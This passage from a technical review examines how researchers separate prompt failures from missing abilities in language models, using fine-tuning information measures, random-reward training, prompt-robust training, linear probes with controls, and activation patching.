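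Donoway and colleagues also consider how the excess per label changes as the training set grows. They regard an early rise as a sign of teaching, and a steady fall as a sign that training brought out an existing ability. With 100 labels, the quick model still absorbs only 0.9 bits, so its excess per label falls from 0.09 to 0.009 bits. Suppose instead that a task combines ten separate facts, and a model can't generalize until it has seen an example of each. If examples arrive at random, this takes about 29 of them on average. Suppose the loss stays at 1 bit for the first 30 labels and then drops to 0.1. After 5 labels, the excess is zero because the final test loss is still 1 bit. With 50 labels, the excess is 27 bits, or 0.54 per label. With 500 labels, it is still 27 bits, so the excess per label falls to 0.054.

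A low excess means little unless the model also improves a lot. The excess is also about zero for a model that learns nothing and for one that could already do the task under the original prompt. The measure depends on the training procedure, since a different learning rate changes how fast the losses fall, so researchers can compare two models only if they train both in the same way. The theory also gives no fixed number of bits that separates revealing an ability from teaching it.

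### Random labels and answer formats

Random labels provide a check on the method. Suppose the training labels are letters drawn at random from four options, with no connection to the questions. A model that gives each letter a probability of 25 percent has a loss of 2 bits every time. Ten labels cost 20 bits, and since nothing in them helps with new items, the final test loss is still 2 bits:

20 − 10 × 2 = 0 bits

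The model may memorize all ten labels during further passes, but this doesn't lower its test loss, so it doesn't count as absorbed information. Donoway and colleagues state the result for random labels in general, but it holds only if the model starts out properly uncertain, a condition they mention only in passing. A model that begins with confident guesses might have an average loss of 3 bits. Training on random labels can teach it to spread probability more evenly across the answers, which lowers the loss to 2 bits and gives a positive excess, although the model has learned nothing about the questions. Too much memorizing can push the excess below zero, because it makes the model confidently wrong on new items.

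The answer format is the more serious complication for anyone studying prompts. If the training examples begin with "The answer is", the model has to learn those words along with the answers. It learns them almost at once, but they may still add many bits on the first example. Suppose they add 5 bits there and almost nothing afterwards. The quick model's excess rises from 0.9 to 5.9 bits, more than the gradual model needed to learn the task itself. An evaluator would then mistake an existing ability for a new one. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer, or converting all answers to a standard form before measuring.

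Learning the format causes the reverse error when the measure is plain accuracy. A few training examples can raise the score just by teaching the model to answer in the form the scorer accepts, which can look as if training had revealed knowledge of the subject.

The paper also previews results from companion experiments with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple stories. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, the excess per token fell steadily when the model already had the ability and rose at first when it did not. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the excess dropped to nearly zero.

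In the most informative of these experiments, researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed for a task that depends on that skill. Teaching the skill first reduced the amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from one that indicates teaching an ability to one that indicates revealing it. Because the researchers knew what the model had learned beforehand, this result is better evidence for the measure than a difference between two models with unknown histories.

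They also trained small sets of added parameters while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When the model already had the ability, this method began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of absorbed information per trained parameter, compared with more than 1 bit for new abilities. The preview gives these figures only as ranges. So far the measure covers only training on labelled examples and has not been extended to reinforcement learning.

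### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning seems to be an even better test, because the reward indicates only whether the model's answer was right, and the model is never shown a solution. In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues removed even that information by assigning rewards at random when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

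Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do whatever raised its score. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a part of the GRPO training method that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 percent of the current probability, a token at 10 percent can rise only to 12 percent, but a token at 90 percent can rise all the way to 100. Habits that are already common can therefore grow more freely than rare ones, whatever the rewards are. The Qwen model, for example, often reasoned by writing program code without running it, and the share of replies that did this rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. Llama 3 and OLMo-2 lacked a comparable habit, and random rewards often failed to help them.

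Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. The standard method treated them alike, while GRPO increasingly favoured whichever option the model had preferred at the start.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a different objection to this result and to six other popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the scores these papers reported for the models before training with scores from the models' developers and a standardized evaluation. In most cases, the papers' starting scores were much too low. In the study of random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 49 percent on MATH-500, but other groups had measured about 64 percent before any such training. Training with random rewards raised the score to about 70 percent, which is a gain of 21 points over the study's baseline but only about 6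 over the higher one.

The critics suspect faults in the original tests, such as an unsuitable answer format, a scoring program that missed answers, poor sampling settings or too low a limit on reply length. If so, fixing the prompt and settings could achieve much of what training did. A result they quote from the original abstract fits this suspicion. Rewarding replies for their format alone, whatever the answer, raised scores by 16.4 points.

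Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, whose parameters were often unavailable. Better testing might have raised the trained models' scores too, and the gain would then be larger than 6 points. Some of the higher baselines also came from prompts with solved examples, while the trained models may have had none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. Their criticism shows that the size of the gain is uncertain, and it supports the idea that the model had the ability before training. An evaluator who compares a trained model with a badly prompted one may also credit the training with a gain that a better prompt template would have produced.

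Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics exam. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If this is the main cause, training revealed something hidden, but it was partly memory of the questions rather than a general ability to solve such problems.

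*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds that the clipping bias is too small to matter, reports gains for models outside the Qwen family, and argues that its own training data is not contaminated. According to the paper, strong models gain because most of their answers are already right, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes. In *Mirage or Method?* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the field's conflicting conclusions to differences in how well the model fits the task.

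*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and training settings. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without improving their capability.

### Random rewards as a test

Mao and colleagues turned the puzzle into a method. If each reward is an independent coin toss, it carries no information about which answers are correct, and they prove that the course of training would be the same under any other answer key. They define the result of the test as the average change over repeated runs:

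gain = average score after random-reward training − score before training

Mao and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, so the model could not have memorized them. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2, trained on 34 billion tokens, gained less than a point on average from either correct or random rewards. At the end of general pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5 percent by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. Soon afterwards, when the developers had begun training the model on selected, more task-focused data, random rewards raised its score from 13.5 percent by 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues call these stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

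Another experiment tested the theory that strong models gain because they produce fewer wrong answers. It trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, on the same stored replies with the same random rewards. When the replies came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since both models received identical material, the quality of the replies can't explain why the later one gained more.

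The results varied widely between runs and between checkpoints. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of the eight runs, which reached scores between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. Across twelve checkpoints from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent.

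A single very good run is more informative, although choosing it requires the correct answers. One of 16 runs with stored replies raised the later checkpoint from 13.5 to 80.0 percent. Choosing the best of 16 runs adds only four bits of information, far too few to teach arithmetic. So the model already had most of what it needed for the task, even though random training seldom brought it out.

The model's existing ability may have been modest. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction, which told the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked last line. The best of 32 runs still improved from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no score rose above 23 percent. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, but it can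 learn to follow such an instruction more reliably, for example by writing out its reasoning or finishing with the answer in the right place.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have found a better way to produce answers. They count this as a capability, but not as proof that the models answer equivalent questions consistently, as one would expect if they had the knowledge. They leave it to future work to test whether random rewards make a model's answers more consistent when the wording changes.

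### Training for the same answer under every prompt

Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Frederic Sadrieh's July 2026 master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compares several ways of doing so on two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with types of task that were not in the training.

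Training can make a model less sensitive to the choice of template without raising its average accuracy. Suppose a model gets each of ten items right under half of the templates, for an average of 50 percent. Training could lead it to get all ten right under every template. Training could also lead it to get the same five right and the other five wrong under every template, which would remove the sensitivity but leave the average at 50 percent. If the original templates had only obstructed an existing ability, we would expect something closer to the first outcome.

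In the thesis, the simplest method, showing the model the training items under many templates, raised the average most but did not reliably make the answers to individual items more stable. Two other methods penalized the model when its predictions or internal representations differed too much between wordings of the same item. Their benefits did not carry over from the training tasks to the new ones.

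Sadrieh's own methods change how training combines the templates. Each template produces a gradient, which specifies how much to raise or lower every parameter, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In the models he measured, at least two templates gave opposite directions for 57 percent of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' total strength. His method Prompt-TIES discards the weakest changes, then picks the direction with the larger total for each parameter and averages only the changes in that direction. If three templates give changes of +4, +2 and −3 for a parameter, the ordinary average is +1, but Prompt-TIES ignores the −3 and applies +3.

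On the two small models, where training could change all the parameters, his methods cut the variance between templates nearly in half with little loss of accuracy. Since average accuracy did not rise, the methods can't simply have extended each item's best result to all templates. Some items must have ended up with worse answers than they had received under their best template.

Sadrieh measures stability only on items that the model solves under at least one template, so that consistent failure doesn't count as robustness. But if the model occasionally solved an item before training and never does afterward, that item drops out, and the remaining items may look more stable. The average therefore has to be reported with the variance.

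He also calculated how much of the sensitivity comes from particular combinations of template and item:

interaction share = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template overall ÷ average gap between the best and worst template for each item)

If a model solves only the first of two items with template A and only the second with template B, it scores 50 percent with both. The overall gap is zero, but the gap on each item is 100 points, so the interaction share is 100 percent. In the thesis this share averaged 54 percent, so no choice of a single template could have removed most of the sensitivity. Guessing may account for part of this figure and part of the brittleness score of Romanou and colleagues.

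The main results use a score that measures how many words a reply shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. Sadrieh chose it because ranking the answer options by probability can hide differences in what a model writes. Replies also score higher when they follow the expected format, so the lower variance may come from learning the format as well as from steadier judgments about the tasks.

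## What a model's internal activations show when a prompt fails

A linear probe doesn't change a model's parameters, so an evaluator who uses one doesn't have to ask whether training the model created the ability. Researchers run the model on a prompt, save its activations (the numbers it computes along the way) and check whether a simple classifier can read the right answer from them. If it can but the model's reply is wrong, the model may have computed the answer even though the prompt failed to elicit it.

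### How a linear probe works

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, often about thirty. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activations. Researchers usually take the activations of the prompt's last token. These can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses them to compute the first token of its reply.

To build a probe for one layer, a researcher runs many labelled items through the model and pairs the activations x₁ to x_d of each item with its correct answer. For a yes-or-no task, the probe is a weighted sum:

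score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

A positive score means yes. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the scores to the labels, with a penalty on large weights to discourage memorizing. With four options, the probe computes a score for each and picks the highest. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out items.

Suppose a model answers 40 percent of the items correctly under template A, but a linear probe on layer 20 predicts the right answer for 68 percent under the same template. The probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can't look up a fact or reason in several steps. The model therefore seems to have done most of the computation needed for those answers by layer 20. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the later layers use the result.

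### Vague and explicit prompts

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, used probes to find out where in a model a poor prompt causes errors. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B, each as a base model and in a version trained to follow instructions. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST2), sorting news into four topics (AG News) and answering MMLU questions. Each task had ten vague prompts, which gave no instructions, and ten explicit ones, which named the task and the permitted labels. Changing a vague prompt to an explicit one adds information, so it changes the prompt's meaning, but the variation in performance within each set of ten is closer to ordinary prompt sensitivity.

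The table gives the base models' average accuracy under log-likelihood scoring, with the standard deviation over the ten prompts.

| Model | Task | Vague prompts | Explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | SST2 | 69.2 ± 7.3 | 85.4 ± 4.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | AG News | 70.4 ± 5.3 | 62.9 ± 5.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | SST2 | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |
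| LLaMA-3.2-3B | MMLU | 37.0 ± 10.8 | 44.6 ± 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | AG News | 66.7 ± 11.0 | 42.9 ± 7.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | SST2 | 75.6 ± 5.8 | 71.7 ± 10.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | MMLU | 37.6 ± 12.3 | 41.6 ± 2.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | AG News | 60.5 ± 7.6 | 49.4 ± 3.8 |

On MMLU, explicit prompts raised the average and nearly removed the spread, also in the versions trained to follow instructions. Most of LLaMA-3.1's gain comes from a few prompts that failed completely. Pecher and colleagues split the vague prompts by how much probability the model gave to the answer letters. Those above the average scored 52.7 percent and those below it 22.4, about what guessing would give. The published averages fit a split of seven to three:

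0.7 × 52.7 + 0.3 × 22.4 = 43.6

Under the three failing prompts, the model gave each answer letter a probability of about 0.02 percent, compared with 3 percent under the other prompts. The model was about to write something other than a letter, so log-likelihood scoring compared four tiny probabilities. Excluding these three prompts would reduce the advantage of explicit wording from thirteen points to about four.

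The AG News results contradict the general conclusion, since explicit prompts lowered the scores of all three base models. This may be because a model can begin to write the label for science and technology in several ways. Under explicit prompts, LLaMA-2 gave this label an average probability of 0.04 percent, compared with 1.5 to 2.8 percent for the other three labels. When the researchers instead searched the written replies for a label, explicit prompts did far better, raising LLaMA-3.1's score from 3.5 to 50.8 percent. On this task, the scoring rule therefore determines which prompts look better.

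Adding two solved examples per label to the vague prompts helped even more than making the wording explicit, raising LLaMA-3.1's accuracy to 60.1 percent on MMLU and 88.6 percent on AG News. Adding examples to the explicit AG News prompts left the model's accuracy at 62.85 percent and barely changed the label probabilities. Such a small effect from eight solved examples is hard to explain, and the examples may not have been included in the model's input.

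Pecher and colleagues trained one probe per layer, using as many labelled training items as there were test items. In the middle layers, the probes did well under both kinds of prompt, only slightly worse than with solved examples. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell to about chance in the last layers. The researchers conclude that the models can solve the tasks internally, whatever the prompt, and fail when they turn the result into output.

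The first half of this conclusion has better evidence than the second. Like the probe, the output layer scores each answer letter with a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change the order of the scores. With explicit prompts, LLaMA-3.1 answered 57 percent of MMLU questions correctly using these sums. So weights that work exist, and if a probe performs at chance on the same activations, its training failed to find them, at least if the probe is applied to the same token. The decline in the last layers may show only that the answer becomes harder to extract with this kind of probe.

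The LLaMA-2 results on MMLU have the same problem. Probes trained on the model's activations stayed near chance in every layer, which Pecher and colleagues attribute to the model's lower capability. But the model scored 41.6 percent with explicit prompts and 57.4 percent when those prompts also included examples, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the activations lack the answer.

### Whether the probe learned the task itself

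A successful probe may have learned the task from the correct labels it was trained on, using the activations only as a description of the text. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the probe on a second task that the model can't have learned.

Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept throughout. "Dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them word by word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

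selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labels. Shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

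*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy, but critics have questioned what it measures. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had looked selective by another test scored 74.5 percent on the control task, which uses random labels for words. Activations identify words, so they contain what a probe needs to learn those labels, and a high control score does not necessarily mean the probe is flawed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, much like the measure Donoway and colleagues later applied to training.

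Random labels are also a less useful control for benchmark items. A probe can memorize a word's random label and reuse it when the word recurs, but a benchmark question usually occurs only once, so a label memorized for it can't help with held-out questions. Even a very powerful probe would therefore score at chance on the control and look perfectly selective.

Shuffled labels can still reveal other shortcuts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests small models on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Its probes trained on shuffled labels scored no better than position alone would allow, while nearly all those trained on correct labels scored close to 100 percent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, because success was more common at early positions.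 All 50 of its main probes beat this control. Such results rule out a probe that merely exploits position or label frequency, but the probe could still have learned the task itself from correct labels.

A classifier that gets the same labels but sees only the text is a better control for that. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 requests to an AI assistant to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. Across four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of new requests. When the models had to state the three labels themselves after four examples, they scored 54 to 69 percent.

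Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0 percent when it answered in words, and the probe on its activations scored 94.0 percent. A text-only classifier that just counts words and letter sequences scored 86.0 percent, so training on the labels, rather than hidden ability, could account for 18 points of the 26-point gap between the model's answers and the probe. The activations did contribute something, because on requests with misleading wording the Llama probe got 60.5 percent right and the best text classifier got 38.6 percent. Choo and colleagues caution that other prompts might get the models to state the labels correctly, and that they didn't test whether the models use the information when choosing tools.

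Pecher and colleagues report no comparable control for their probes. A classifier can learn sentiment and news topics fairly well from the words themselves, so high probe scores on those tasks may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model had worked out. MMLU is a stricter test, because a probe that only computes a weighted sum can hardly learn from other questions which letter is right in chemistry or law. But on MMLU, probes of LLaMA-3.1's middle layers did significantly better under explicit prompts than under vague ones, so some of the loss from vague prompts had already occurred before the final layers.

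### Facts a model ranks correctly but does not write

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took more care to ensure that the probe couldn't learn the tested facts during training. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician is signed to and who wrote a book. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

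Their measure of knowledge is how well a scoring method ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones:

knowledge = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal method ranks answers better than every external method, by a statistically significant margin. A method's score is the fraction of right-wrong answer pairs in which it ranks the right answer higher. With two right phrasings and three wrong answers there are six pairs, so ranking five correctly gives 0.83. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The researchers tried the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and a candidate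 answer.

All three models showed such a gap. On average, internal knowledge was 40 percent higher in relative terms, as when a score rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, so its size depends on the model. The comparison with "True" matters because recognizing a name is easier than recalling it, and the probe still did better when the model was also shown the candidate.

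In the most striking cases, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it in sampling. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56 percent of the questions every answer was wrong. When they added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate on 9 percent of all questions, or about a sixth of those for which every sample was wrong. A random ranking would do that well only if each question had about five different wrong candidates, and a thousand samples of a hard question probably contain many more. The probe could have responded to some other difference between the added answers and the sampled ones, but it would have to be a trait that generally goes with being right.

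Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12 percent in relative terms over the model's ordinary reply. A further 40 percent gain was not possible because the right answers never appeared among the samples.

A better prompt might not reveal these hidden facts. Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but they tested only one wording of each to save computation. Rephrasing the question might reveal some of the facts. But it's possible that no prompt would reveal the others, in which case the model stores information about the answer but has no usable ability to give it.

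### Changing the activations instead of reading them

A probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use in its reply. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and checking what the model then produces. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) did this with small image generators. In one experiment, a generator was trained on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles and tested on drawing a small blue one, which it had never seen. For part of the training, it failed when given an ordinary prompt but drew the right picture when the researchers systematically changed its internal representations. Ordinary prompts began to work only later.

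Park and colleagues describe this as competence ahead of performance. They suspect larger models also acquire abilities in this order, but their main evidence comes from 32-by-32-pixel images of simple shapes. Mao and colleagues have since found something similar in the two OLMo-2 language model checkpoints that had the same arithmetic score but then gained very different amounts from identical training.

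In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) replaced the internal state a model produced from one prompt template with the state it produced from another template of the same meaning, then measured the remaining gap between the two templates' log-probabilities for the correct answer. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the gap averaged 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway through and to 0.73 at three quarters. If the logarithms are natural, the typical difference in probability shrank from twelvefold to twofold.

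Liu and Chu take this as proof that the distance between internal states causes prompt sensitivity. But we would expect some reduction anyway, because the replacement makes the rest of one computation more like the other, and a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again. The experiment shows that wording affects the state well before the last layers. This is some evidence against the idea that the model computes the same answer under every prompt and loses it only at the end, although these templates differed less from each other than Pecher and colleagues' vague and explicit prompts did.

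### Confidence and sensitivity

A model's output probabilities give another clue to what happens on items where the prompt matters. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, gave several open models the same items under 12 templates and measured how often two templates disagree about an item. If a model gets the item right under c of them, the score is:

sensitivity = c × (12 − c) ÷ 66

With 66 pairs of templates, the sensitivity score is 0 if all templates succeed or all fail, 0.17 if one fails and 0.41 if three do. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the model's most likely answer token, averaged over the templates. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, confidence was highest on the items with the lowest sensitivity in all three models they examined.

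Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a new template cuts the odds of the model's preferred option over its only serious rival by 40 percent. If the preferred option started at 55 percent, it falls to 42 and the answer changes, but if it started at 95 percent, it falls only to 92 and the answer stays the same.

Liu and Chu's analysis, which used the same 12 templates on 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, did not measure confidence, but its central formula points the same way:

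change in log-probability ≤ slope × distance between the two internal states

The slope is how strongly the log-probability of the correct answer responds to small changes in the activations. At the output layer, the log-probability of an answer with probability p responds to that answer's own score (its logit) at a rate of 1 − p. This rate is 0.05 when p is 95 percent and 0.5 when p is 50 percent, so a model that is confidently right should react less to the same change in activations. Within each model series, the average of this upper limit also rose with the *ProSA* sensitivity score.

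Other parts of the analysis are less secure. The formula is an approximation for small distances, and it gives only an upper limit, so the actual change could be small. Liu and Chu report that the distance between two equivalent prompts grows from near 0 to about 70 across the layers of Llama3.2-3B, and contrast this with an image classifier that brings similar inputs closer together. For the classifier, they scaled all activations to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They evidently didn't do this for the language models, so some of the growth may reflect larger activations in later layers.

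They also found that templates explained more of the variation in the models' output scores than the questions did, except in the two smallest GPT-2 models. But a template that makes all four answer letters more likely, as explicit prompts did for Pecher and colleagues, can change the scores a lot without changing which letter scores highest.

The link between confidence and sensitivity mildly favours brittleness. Sensitive items tend to be those on which the model barely prefers one option, so small influences can decide the answer. If a bad template had merely blocked a firm answer, the model should be confident under the other templates. Zhuo and colleagues' averages can't rule this out, because an item with 95 percent confidence under six templates and 35 percent under the other six has the same average as an item with 65 percent under all twelve. The first pattern would suggest hidden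 capacity, but detecting it would require confidence figures for each template.

A more capable model can also be more sensitive to its prompt. On programming problems, GPT-4o averaged 79.8 percent with a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama-3-70B averaged 70.8 percent with 0.07. Zhuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's higher sensitivity came from hard problems, which it often solved under some templates, while Llama tended to fail under every template on the problems it found hard. They call the two types "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities". More capable models aren't always more sensitive, though. Rabanser and colleagues later found that the newest agents were generally more accurate and also somewhat more robust to paraphrase.
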